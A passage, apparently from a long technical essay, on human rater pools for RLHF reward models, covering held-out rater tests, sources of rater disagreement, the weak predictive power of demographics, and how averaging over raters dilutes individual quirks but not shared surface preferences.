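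1. Keep a rater ID with every comparison. Some public datasets make the test impossible at this point. Jha had to drop HelpSteer2, for instance, because it comes without IDs.
2. Divide both the raters and the prompts. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses four sets: training data, the same people on new prompts, new people on the old prompts, and new people on new prompts. Without new prompts for the training raters, $G$ would mix unfamiliar people with unfamiliar questions.
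3. Count how many raters and prompts appear on both sides of a split that should separate them. The number has to be zero. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), a classifier for human preferences scored 84.5% when each test example had its mirror image in the training data. After a split that kept each pair together, its accuracy was between 56% and 62%, depending on other corrections.
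4. Train the reward model, then have both sets of raters judge the same new pairs. If they judge different topics, a difference in topic can look like a difference in taste.
5. Swap the groups and repeat, as Ouyang and colleagues did, so that careless or unusual raters count on both sides.
6. If a gap remains, borrow the 2019 control. Move some of the held-out raters' comparisons into training, keep the size of the training set constant, and see whether accuracy on their other comparisons goes up.

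The warning about topics in the fourth step comes from work on personalisation. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a few articles linked to a user and asked it to categorise another. Substituting a random person's articles lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, but most of this loss appeared to come from the change in topic rather than from anything the model had learned about the individual. The category labels of those articles alone reproduced 86% of the loss. When the researchers matched the substitute articles to the originals by category and similarity of content, the loss shrank to 0.9 points.

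The number of held-out raters matters more than the number of comparisons each one makes. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, derive a bound on how far a reward model's measured error can stray from its error across a whole population. With $m$ raters making $n$ comparisons each, its leading term is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{W}{n} + B\right)}$$

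where $W$ is how much the error varies within one rater's comparisons and $B$ is how much the average error varies from rater to rater. More comparisons per person shrink only the part with $W$. They derived this for a fixed model, but the same reasoning applies to a set of held-out raters. If a model's accuracy varied between individuals with a standard deviation of eight points, then eight held-out raters would give an average with a standard error of 2.8 points, as large as the whole InstructGPT gap, even if they rated forever.

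Even a low $G$ doesn't rule out that the policy has picked up raters' habits, as the example of the rater who likes summaries shows. To check, a developer would have to train one policy on the ratings from each half of the raters, with the same prompts and instructions, and measure features such as summaries, length and favourite words in the outputs. Training several policies per half with different random seeds would show how much these measurements vary by chance. If the halves differ by more than that, the raters are the likely reason.

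### Transfer gaps since 2025

Researchers now split their data by rater more often, but usually to measure how well a model adapts to a new person. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) divides the users of two preference datasets into equal groups, one seen in training and one unseen. *LoRe* (2025) defines separate accuracies for seen and unseen users. In both, the model gets some of the unseen users' comparisons before the test and adjusts to them. The resulting accuracy is useful for judging a personal assistant, but it reveals little about a single policy that has to serve everyone without adjusting to each person.

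Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, comes closer with an ordinary pooled reward model. Trained on 1,113 participants in PRISM, the multi-country preference dataset, the model predicted 64.00% of choices by 278 others. That is lower than InstructGPT's 69.6%, but it doesn't show that PRISM's participants are harder to generalise across. Measuring the gap would also require the model's accuracy on new comparisons by the training participants. PRISM also can't supply the shared pairs in the fourth step, because each participant rated only their own conversations. Any gap measured on it would partly reflect differences in what people chose to talk about.

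Romanova and colleagues trained a news categorisation model on half of their 323 users and tested it on both halves, then swapped the halves. Accuracy averaged 78.4% on users from the training half and 73.8% on the others, a gap of 4.6 points. This gap may not carry over to reward models, because sorting articles is different from judging answers and their model saw each user's history. The 2.8-point figure from InstructGPT is still the more direct estimate for reward models, though it comes from a single small pool of raters in 2022.

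## Why do raters disagree, and how much do their demographics explain?

A transfer gap can only arise if raters differ in some lasting way. Even OpenAI's screened raters disagreed in 27% of comparisons, but some of those disagreements would disappear if the same people judged the same outputs again, and others come from the instructions or the outputs rather than the people. The lasting differences may or may not correlate with demographics, and recruiting from more groups does little to offset a taste that is equally common in all of them.

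### Five sources of disagreement

Suppose two raters compare the same two answers and choose differently. One of them may have misread an answer. The instructions may have been vague, so that one judged accuracy and the other tone. Each answer may be better in some respect. One rater may have had no opinion and made one up because the form required a choice. Or the two may have different tastes or values. In all five cases, the data show one vote for each answer. Researchers can begin to separate these causes by having the same person judge the same item again.

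| Source | If the same rater judges the item again | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | She usually corrects it | More labels |
| Vague instructions | She usually repeats her answer | Clearer instructions |
| Ambiguous item | She may choose either answer | More raters per item, or a "no preference" option |
| Answer made up on the spot | Her answer may change with the wording or the order | Letting raters skip the question |
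| Stable taste or values | She repeats her answer | Deciding whose preference counts |

Asking the same rater to judge again can't show whether a disagreement comes from vague instructions or a real difference in taste, because raters usually interpret the instructions the same way each time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. A rater who always rewards emotional support would pass any consistency test. A reward model would learn her interpretation just as it learns a quirk, but the developer could fix the problem by rewriting one line of the guidelines.

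### Raters who disagree with themselves

People sometimes answer survey questions even when they have no opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same policy question twice, months apart, gave essentially random answers. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for them in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset whose raters score the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

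One PRISM participant gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions when a chatbot answered "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" Another gave scores of 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone gave an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever seems relevant. Four looked like misreadings or confusion about the task, and one looked like a genuine but unsettled opinion.

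Those proportions are weaker evidence than they look, because the classification depends heavily on the content being rated. An inconsistent score for a greeting counts as a non-attitude because people have little reason to hold an opinion about a greeting. But a rater who made a mistake while scoring a greeting would be put in the same category.

PluriHarms provides a cleaner test because it contains three pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Three pairs are too few to estimate a general rate, but 16.7% is a lot for gaps that large. The paper also reports a higher inconsistency rate of 36% for PluriHarms, but that figure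 includes pairs in which one prompt really was more harmful than the other.

If made-up answers varied at random, they would average out like any other random error. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that they don't. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. (The paper's abstract presents the 13 points as the effect of removing raters, but the results section reports it as the gap between the two halves. Dropping the less consistent half would move the average by about half as much.)

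The 18.6% is hard to interpret because removing raters at random would also flip some close majorities, and the paper's main text doesn't include that number. The scale may also explain part of the pattern. Someone who scores nearly every prompt above 90 has no room to be 15 points inconsistent, so on a list of mostly dangerous requests, strict raters will look consistent whether or not they think harder about their answers. A developer who drops inconsistent raters as careless could then adopt a stricter standard of harm without meaning to. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological variables explained little or nothing about who was inconsistent, so developers can't avoid the problem by recruiting people of a particular background.

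### What an agreement statistic measures

Papers usually summarise disagreement in a single number. Krippendorff's alpha, one of the most common, compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement that chance would produce:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is how often two labels for the same item differ, and $D_e$ is how often two labels would differ if you drew them at random from the whole dataset. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. Alpha is negative when raters disagree more often than they would by chance. For scores on a scale, a version of the formula counts large differences more heavily than small ones.

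Suppose two raters compare ten pairs of answers and agree on eight, so $D_o$ is 0.2. If the first and second answers each received ten of the 20 votes, two votes drawn at random would differ with probability $2 \times 10 \times 10 / (20 \times 19)$, or 0.53, and alpha would be 0.62. If the first answer received 16 of the 20 votes, that probability would be 0.34 and alpha would be 0.41. Alpha is lower in the second case, even though the raters still agree on eight pairs, because two people who usually pick the first answer would often agree even if they ignored the content.

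Alpha doesn't indicate why the raters disagreed. In the case with an alpha of 0.62, the two disagreements could be slips, or they could come from the only two pairs in which one answer ends with a summary, which one rater likes and the other doesn't. If both raters liked summaries, they would agree more and alpha would go up, so a developer who relies on it might think the data had improved.

### The same people, asked differently

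Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, looked for the main source of disagreement by collecting labels for the same data under different conditions. They took 720 prompts, each with two responses, from Anthropic's public preference data and recruited 33 computer science students. Each student scored individual responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose the better of the two responses to the same prompts or marked neither as better. Two students judged each prompt. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined in the instructions.

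Agreement was moderate in both formats. Weighted kappa, another statistic that corrects for chance, was 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for preferences. This doesn't support the common belief that people compare answers more reliably than they score them. When Dsouza and Kovatchev left out the items with the widest disagreement, kappa rose to 0.70 or higher, and they describe the remaining data as high quality. That judgment is partly circular, since removing disagreements always raises agreement.

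Two students who compared the same pair of responses made the same choice 59% of the time. When Dsouza and Kovatchev inferred each student's preference from her separate scores, it matched her direct choice 60% of the time. By this measure, changing the format altered the judgment about as much as changing the student. The 60% figure somewhat understates the students' consistency, because two equal scores can't match a definite choice. When "no preference" is counted as compatible with either answer, the students agreed with themselves 88% of the time and with each other 81%.

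Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that the formats produced different lists of contentious items. The overlap between the two lists was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that an item's difficulty depends more on the experimental design than on the item, but the data don't support a claim that strong. Unrelated lists of the same lengths would overlap by only about 0.11 to 0.15, so the items evidently matter to some extent. With two students per item, luck also partly determines which items show a wide gap. Measuring the effect of luck would require some students to do the same format twice. Dsouza and Kovatchev name the choice of annotators as another source of disagreement, but by this they mean people versus language models, and they didn't compare different groups of people.

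### When disagreement carries information

Many researchers now think rater disagreement is worth keeping. They call it "human label variation", often citing a 2022 paper by Barbara Plank, and argue that some items have no single correct label. If 95% of raters find one joke offensive and 55% find another offensive, a majority vote gives both jokes the same label, even though a developer might well want a model to treat them differently.

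Averages can hide differences too. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) describes a Reddit comment that four men and four women rated on a five-point scale of offensiveness. The men chose the second and third points. Two of the women chose the lowest point, one the middle and one the highest. Both groups have the same average, although one woman had a strong reaction and no man did. Eight people are too few to establish how men and women differ.

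Most of the evidence that groups differ comes from research on offensive language. Sap and colleagues (2022) found that conservative raters were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and other researchers found that LGBTQ raters judged homophobic content more harshly. But Biester and colleagues (2022) compared men and women on four labelling tasks and found no significant differences.

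Reliably measuring how raters split on an item takes many ratings. DICES, a 2023 dataset of safety judgments, averages 81 per item. If raters are evenly divided, the estimated split has a standard error of 5.6 percentage points with 81 ratings and 35 points with two. Preference datasets with one or two ratings per pair therefore can't distinguish real disagreement from a rater's mistake. More raters don't solve the problem of non-attitudes, where people with no opinion make up an answer, because 81 made-up answers will also produce a split. A dataset would also need some raters to judge the same item more than once.

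### Do demographics predict what a person will say?

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether information about a rater's group helps a model predict that rater's labels. The fallacy is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. The researchers used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans, each of whom had labelled 20 to 120 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Their baseline was a language model with a separate output layer for each rater. They then added a layer shared by raters of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation, testing one attribute at a time.

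As a control, the researchers shuffled the raters into random groups of the same sizes, to test whether any improvement came from the demographic information or just from the extra layer. Neither the real groups nor the random ones helped. For men, macro-averaged F1, which gives toxic and non-toxic labels equal weight, was 68.0 for the baseline, 67.7 with real gender groups and 67.6 with random ones. For women, the scores were 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4, in the same order. None of the differences for any attribute was statistically significant.

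A follow-up, *Beyond Demographics* (2025), reached a similar conclusion with fine-tuned large language models. Descriptions of a rater's gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve predictions, while training on the rater's own past labels improved them by a relatively large margin.

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) reached the opposite conclusion using the same toxicity dataset in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*. They combined eight rater attributes, including political ideology, income and the importance of religion, and trained a model to give similar representations to raters who labelled alike. Their model scored an F1 of 0.645, against 0.543 for a model with a separate layer per rater. On a hate speech dataset, the scores were 0.725 and 0.608.

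Zhang and Çöltekin blame the earlier result on the separate layers, which have to learn a person's habits from about 20 labels or fewer. They also argue that single attributes are too crude, a limitation that Orlikowski and colleagues had raised themselves. Both explanations are plausible, and they suggest that the two studies asked different questions. Orlikowski and colleagues asked whether a group label adds anything to a model that already has the person's own labels. Zhang and Çöltekin asked whether a detailed profile does better than a layer trained on very few labels. The answer to the first question could be no and the answer to the second yes. (The studies also sampled different comments and drew the line between toxic and non-toxic at different points on the scale, so their scores aren't comparable.)

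But the gain could also come from the model recognizing individual raters. Zhang and Çöltekin split their data by text and not by rater, so many people appear in both the training and the test data. Judging from their counts, this includes about two thirds of the test raters in the toxicity data and all but one in the hate speech data. A combination of eight attributes can come close to identifying a person. The model may therefore have used the profile to learn one rater's habits, much as Geva and colleagues' model used a writer's ID, without learning anything about groups. The main comparison lacks a simple control for this, which would be to assign each rater someone else's profile and keep it the same in training and testing. If accuracy stayed high, the profiles would be serving to identify individual raters.

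### What happens with new raters

In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) avoided the problem by testing hate speech models only on comments and raters that were not in the training data. For each of two versions of the task, they made 1,400 random splits of the data and compared a model given only the text with one also given the rater's demographics. They measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a comment that a rater marked as hateful higher than one that a rater did not. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

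Demographics helped most when the data were split so that raters had largely agreed on the training comments and disagreed on the test comments. Cai and Zafarani suggest that agreement in training makes stable patterns easier to learn, while disagreement in testing leaves more for demographics to explain. In a favourable example, with an architecture suited to the task, adding demographics raised AUC from 64.73 to 66.01, while adding shuffled demographics lowered it slightly, to 64.54. In an unfavourable example, the effect was −0.01. The demographics therefore carried some real information, but even under good conditions they raised AUC by little more than one point.

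Adding rater demographics produced larger gains on POPQUORN, a dataset of 1,500 comments with 262 raters. One small fine-tuned model improved by 7.5 points, but from a poor baseline. It reached only 69.0, while several other models scored above 71 from the text alone. Putting demographics in the prompts of three models, without any training, lowered all three scores on POPQUORN by 2 to 8 points.

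Occhipinti and colleagues tested such prompts by asking 23 open-weight language models to judge texts, first with no profile and then as a member of a given demographic group. Adding a profile moved the judgments closer to those of real people in majority groups but further from those of people in minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness. On the Reddit comment described earlier, one Llama model told to answer as a woman assigned 84% probability to "not offensive at all", the rating that two of the four women gave. A developer who simulates minority raters this way instead of recruiting them could get judgments further from their views than the model would give with no profile.

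### Small for individuals, larger for groups

*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the disagreement demographics explain. In three datasets, including DICES and POPQUORN, no single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation among raters of the same item. In DICES, the maximum was 1.7%. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

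Even shares this small can reflect a sizeable difference between groups. Suppose two equally large groups judge a comment, and 62% of one group and 38% of the other find it offensive. Group membership then explains only about 6% of the variation. Predicting each person's answer from her group would be right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip, yet the majorities of the two groups disagree. If group membership explained 1.7% of the variation, the corresponding split would be 56.5% against 43.5%.

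Wang and colleagues use this to explain why earlier studies conflict. They treat a judgment as the sum of how people in general see the item, a shift associated with the rater's demographics, and an individual remainder. When a model predicts the average of $n$ raters, its expected squared error is

$$\text{error in the predicted average} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the individual remainder. Better demographic information can reduce only the error in the predicted average. For a single rater, the individual remainder is so large that an improvement is hard to see. For 81 raters, the remainder has almost disappeared.

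Their results roughly fit this account. When they prompted language models to reason about a rater's demographics, accuracy on individual raters barely changed, from 58.7% to 58.8%, but the squared error for the average of all raters fell from 0.191 to 0.128. The size of that improvement is odd, because the average of everyone doesn't depend on any one rater's background. A model that sees only the text has little basis for giving different answers for different raters, so the average of its answers will be close to all yes or all no. Varying the profile produces a mixture of answers, which will often be closer to a real split even if the profiles are wrong, and this may explain part of the improvement. Testing the models with shuffled profiles would show how much.

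Demographics are a poor guide to an individual rater's taste, and two raters with the same profile can have very different quirks. Groups can still differ on average, particularly on offensive language, and those differences matter when a rater pool leaves a group out.

On other topics, the averages may hardly differ. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, collected about 23,000 judgments from 550 people on everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager who fears layoffs should admit it to an anxious team. Each dilemma had one option that expressed a trait, such as empathy or assertiveness, and one that didn't. English and American raters both chose the assertive option 49% of the time. Men chose the empathetic option 43% of the time and women 41%. The largest gap between age groups was six points, with 47% of choices by people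 under 35 favouring empathy and 41% of those by people aged 45 to 54. (The only larger gaps involved a handful of ratings by people who selected "other" as their gender.)

Taubenfeld and colleagues describe this as a degree of stability across demographic groups. That is fair for the overall tendencies, but the groups may still have disagreed on particular dilemmas. For example, men might favour the empathetic option in half of the dilemmas and women in the other half, giving both groups the same average. Even people who answered at random would choose each option about half the time. Most participants lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of nationality.

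### When is a difference a quirk?

Suppose a gay rater gives a homophobic joke a much lower score than the other raters. Coyne argues that whether this score is a mistake depends on whether raters are there to extend the designers' judgment, to provide evidence or to decide on the public's behalf. If they provide evidence about what causes harm, the rater may have noticed something the others missed, and the pool needs a wide range of experience even if it doesn't match the population. If they provide evidence about what the community thinks, the pool should match the community, and the low score counts in proportion.

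Whether the rater who likes summaries has a quirk also depends on her job. If the developer hired her to judge usefulness, her preference is a quirk. But if ten raters are a random sample of users and their job is to report what they like, her votes are evidence that some users, perhaps one in ten, like summaries. The mistake would then be giving summaries to everyone.

When raters extend the designers' judgment or report on facts, low agreement suggests that something has gone wrong. But Coyne argues that agreement is the wrong test for raters who represent a population, because the population may be divided. In that case, an agreement score (alpha) of 0.4 could accurately reflect the division.

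Instructions often leave raters' role unclear. A rater asked which output best fits company policy is extending the designers' judgment. One asked whether most people would find an output offensive is reporting on the community, and one asked whether the system should be able to produce it is closer to casting a vote. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which could mean any of these roles. Coyne suspects that such instructions partly explain why raters agree so little. Two people with identical values could score the same joke differently if one applied what she took to be company policy and the other gave her own opinion.

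## How much bias can averaging over more raters remove?

Once a developer has collected enough comparisons for raters' random errors to average out, four things still influence each judgment: the quality they were hired to judge, surface preferences that all raters share, biases common to a group of raters, and the individual rater's quirks. Adding raters dilutes the individual quirks and adding groups dilutes the group biases, but neither reduces the preferences that all raters share.

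### What averaging leaves in the score

A model could answer the same prompt in many ways, and the variance of each part of a rater's liking measures how much that part changes from one answer to the next. For instance, a rater who cares a lot about summaries scores answers that have a summary very differently from answers that don't, so her quirk has a high variance.

Take $n$ raters who do equal shares of the work and come in equal numbers from $k$ groups. If the parts are independent of one another, and quirks and skews are independent between raters and groups, the variance of the raters' average liking is

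$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{quality}} + \sigma^2_{\text{shared}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{group}}}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{quirk}}}{n}$$

Averaging over $n$ raters scales each rater's quirk by $1/n$, so independent quirks with variance $\sigma^2_{\text{quirk}}$ add only $\sigma^2_{\text{quirk}}/n$ to the variance of the average. Group skew shrinks the same way with the number of groups. Averaging does not shrink the shared term, because every new rater brings the same preference.

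This simplifies by treating the reward model's score as how much the raters like a response on average. A reward model learns from votes, in which a weak preference counts as much as a strong one.

### What happens when a developer selects for the score

Averaging only changes the score. To see the effect on the outputs, suppose the developer generates 16 outputs per prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 lies on average $z = 1.77$ standard deviations above the mean. If the parts are also independent and normal, selection raises each of them by

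$$\text{gain}_j = z\,\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_{\text{total}}}$$

where $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of that part in the average. An output usually gets a very high score because several of its parts are high at once, and a part that varies more accounts for more of the excess.

Say the variances for a single rater are 1.0 for quality, 0.5 for the shared preference, 0.3 for group skew and 1.2 for her quirk. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured such a split for a real reward model. They give the following gains:

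| Pool | Quality | Shared preference | Group skew | Quirks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rater | 1.02 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 1.22 |
| 100 raters, 1 group | 1.31 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| 10 raters, 10 groups | 1.37 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 100 raters, 10 groups | 1.42 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Selecting among 16 outputs using one rater's judgments favours her quirk more than quality. Averaging over a hundred raters from ten groups almost eliminates the effect of quirks and increases the quality gain from the same 16 outputs by about 40%, because the selection no longer depends on one person's tastes.

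The pull towards the shared preference also rises by about 40%, for the same reason. It stays at half the quality gain in every row, so it doesn't grow relative to quality, but the outputs do move further towards whatever surface feature the raters all favour. This matters if a slightly longer answer does no harm but a much longer one does.

Using a hundred raters from one group increases the pull of that group's skew from 0.31 to 0.39. Ten raters from ten groups do better on quality than a hundred from one, if the variances I've assumed here are roughly right.

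The developer could also use the better score to choose from fewer outputs. Choosing the best of six with the broad pool gives the same quality gain (1.02) and the same pull towards the shared preference (0.51) as choosing the best of 16 with one rater. The other two pulls are close to zero.

The KL-penalised training described earlier allows the same choice. Under these assumptions, the training raises each part by that part's variance divided by $\tau$, regardless of the other parts. If the developer keeps $\tau$ fixed, removing the quirks leaves the pull towards the shared preference unchanged. If the developer lowers $\tau$ so that the policy drifts as far as it did before, that pull increases.

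### How many independent raters is a pool worth?

A standard way to summarise the limits of averaging is to ask how many independent raters would give an equally precise average. If the errors of any two raters have correlation $r$, then $n$ raters are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

At $r = 0.3$, ten raters count as 2.7 independent raters, and a hundred count as 3.26. The number can never exceed $1/r$, or about 3.3, however many people the developer hires. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied dependent sources in general and found that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly.

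In the example above, everything except quality counts as error, and its variance for one rater is 2.0. Two raters from different groups share only the surface preference, so their errors have a correlation of 0.5/2.0, or 0.25. For two raters from the same group, the correlation is 0.40. Averaging a hundred raters from one group therefore reduces the error variance as much as averaging 2.5 independent raters would, and a hundred raters from ten groups are equivalent to 3.7. Averaging the hundred raters from ten groups removes nearly all of the quirks, so almost all the remaining error is the shared preference, which another thousand raters would not reduce.

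Machine learning researchers know a more general version of this result from ensembles, which average the predictions of several models. *DICE* (2021), a paper on ensembles of neural networks, gives the bias–variance–covariance decomposition that Ueda and Nakano published in 1996. With raters in place of models, it reads

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - t)^2\big] = \overline{\text{bias}}^2 + \frac{1}{n}\,\overline{\text{var}} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{n}\Big)\,\overline{\text{covar}}$$

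Here $\bar f$ is the raters' average judgment of one output, $t$ is its true quality, and the expectation is over the raters the developer might hire. The bias is the raters' average error, the variance is how much individual raters scatter around their expected judgment, and the covariance is how much pairs of raters err together. The shared preference is bias, so $n$ doesn't affect it. Quirks contribute only to the variance. Group skew contributes to the variance and also produces covariance between raters from the same group, which hiring more raters from that group doesn't reduce.

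The covariance can also be negative, as *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) points out. If one rater loves summaries, a developer could hire another who hates them, and their biases would cancel faster than those of two random hires. But the developer would have to know the quirk and find someone with the opposite one. The decomposition also assumes a simple average, so it doesn't cover majority votes, which raise separate problems when groups conflict.

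### Estimates of the correlation

The correlation between preference raters' errors is hard to measure because doing so requires knowing the true quality. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives the closest estimate, using data with 100 human labels per item. The tasks are about inference, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority label serves as the truth. Ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on the three datasets, which implies a correlation between 0.08 and 0.16.

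The correlation is probably higher for preference data. If most people make the same mistake, the majority label is wrong too, so a shared surface preference wouldn't count as an error in this test. Kohli also drew the ten labels from the pooled answers without tracking who gave them. That leaves out any habit a rater carries from one item to the next, and the remaining correlation comes mostly from some items being harder than others.

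Kohli mainly studied language models as judges, which some developers use alongside or instead of human raters. Nine models from seven families were equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. On one dataset, their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Weighting the judges by accuracy hardly helped.

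Using models from different companies didn't make them independent, either. The correlation between two models was only about 0.05 lower when they came from different families. Recruiting human raters more broadly may have the same limitation, since people from different countries may also make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat more independence among ten other models, which were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Even so, a test that treated all their votes as independent found a significant difference in 79% of simulated panels, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair of outputs once.

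### More raters per pair, or more pairs?

A developer with money for 10,000 labels could have ten people judge each of 1,000 pairs, or have one person judge each of 10,000 pairs. Most developers seem to do something close to one label per pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) discards three of the four labels on each pair in MultiPref to imitate typical RLHF data.

How much the quirks are diluted depends mainly on the number of different people in the pool, and the number who judge each pair makes little difference. With ten raters, the quirk variance in the example is about 0.12 whether each pair gets ten labels or one, but one label per pair covers ten times as many pairs. Hiring a hundred people to do a hundred labels each would reduce the variance to 0.012 for the same number of labels. The developer has to assign the pairs at random, though, so that no subject depends on only a few raters.

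A larger pool also requires more recruiting and training, and some projects keep the pool very small. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, relied on fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the paper's authors. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. On average, each annotator supplied more than 5% of the labels.

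Having several people judge each pair can also make a quirk look stronger if the developer keeps only the majority vote. In the earlier example, the answer with a summary won 55% of otherwise equal pairs when one of ten raters judged each pair. If all ten judge every pair and a coin decides ties, it wins 62%, and its score advantage rises from 0.20 to 0.50. Majority votes exaggerate small differences in quality by a similar factor, so the balance between quality and quirk hardly changes. But a developer who doesn't change $\tau$ will get more summaries. Training on all ten votes separately avoids this exaggeration.

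Research on training with noisy labels mostly supports one label per item. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) concluded that labeling many examples once is better than labeling a few repeatedly, as long as the workers are good enough. But in simulations in *ActiveLab* (2023), second labels on selected examples appeared vital once more than 20% of labels were wrong.

Preference data may fall on either side of that limit. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 73% of the time. If every disagreement were a mistake, and raters made mistakes independently and equally often, each would be wrong on about 16% of pairs. On the same assumptions, the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers would imply about 25%. Both figures overestimate random error, because many disagreements come from taste, so I lean towards single labels. But the ActiveLab simulations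 used data from a wall-following robot, and the limit for preference data could be quite different.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which uses some of a panel's votes on an item to predict how the panel will label it, found a similar result. Spreading a fixed budget over many items beat concentrating it on fewer in all 15 settings tested, and 14 of the differences were significant. On one dataset of emotion labels, the first additional vote on an item reduced the prediction loss by 0.58 and the second by 0.22.

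### When several labels per item are worth it

The advice changes if the developer wants to know how divided people are. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained models to predict the full spread of human answers to an item. About ten annotators per item gave most of the achievable improvement in matching that spread. Learning which items people disagree about took 20 to 50 annotators per item.

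The same applies to test sets. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated a model that matched human raters and a slightly worse one, then looked for the smallest number of ratings that could tell them apart. When they scored the models by agreement with the majority label, one rater per item was usually best. When they compared the full distribution of answers, they often needed fewer ratings in total but many more per item. For toxicity labels, the best design had 1,000 ratings with 120 per comment, which covers only eight comments. I wouldn't trust a test set that small, and the simulation can't show which kinds of comment it would miss, because it draws every comment from one fitted distribution.

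That simulation also treats every rating as coming from a different person. A follow-up by Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings and kept track of who gave them. In the toxicity data, where the same raters judge a batch of 20 comments, the ratings needed to compare models by majority label rose from 500 to 2,500. When models were compared by the full distribution of ratings instead, the best number of raters per comment rose from 9 to 20. On DICES, the dataset of safety judgments, it rose from 40 to 100, the most tested. A rater who judges 20 comments brings the same quirks to all of them, so her 20 ratings are less informative than 20 ratings from different people.

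Spreading the work over more people has a drawback if the developer also wants to learn something about each of them. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) combines rankings from several judges. Adding judges improved the combined ranking when there were many comparisons in total, but made it worse when there were few, because each judge then contributed too little data. An ordinary reward model doesn't have this problem because it estimates nothing about individual raters.

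### Unequal shares of the work

The formula for the total variance assumes that all raters label the same amount of data. If rater $i$ supplies a share $w_i$ of the labels, the quirk variance is multiplied by $\sum w_i^2$ instead of $1/n$, so the pool dilutes quirks as much as $1/\sum w_i^2$ equally active raters would. About 20 workers supplied 80% of the data for Anthropic's early assistant, so that pool was equivalent to at most about 31 equally active raters, whatever the total number of workers.

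Unequal groups matter even more. Suppose one of the ten groups in the example supplies 80% of the labels and the other nine split the rest evenly. The pool is then equivalent to about one and a half equal groups, and the gain for group skew is 0.26 instead of 0.04. A single rater gave 0.31, so using ten groups has removed very little of the skew.

Making labelling more efficient could worsen the imbalance. Liu and colleagues review methods for choosing which rater should judge each pair, usually favouring those whose answers are expected to be most informative. Many of these methods use a single reliability score, so they might well send more work to the rater who likes summaries because she is consistent. Capping each rater's share of the labels would limit the damage.

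### Rare features and heavy optimisation

The selection formula also assumes normal distributions, so it leaves out features that are rare but get a very high score. Suppose the shared preference in the example is for a particular flattering opening that appears in 1% of outputs and adds 7.1 to the score, which gives the same variance of 0.5 as before. The pool is the good one, with a hundred raters from ten groups.

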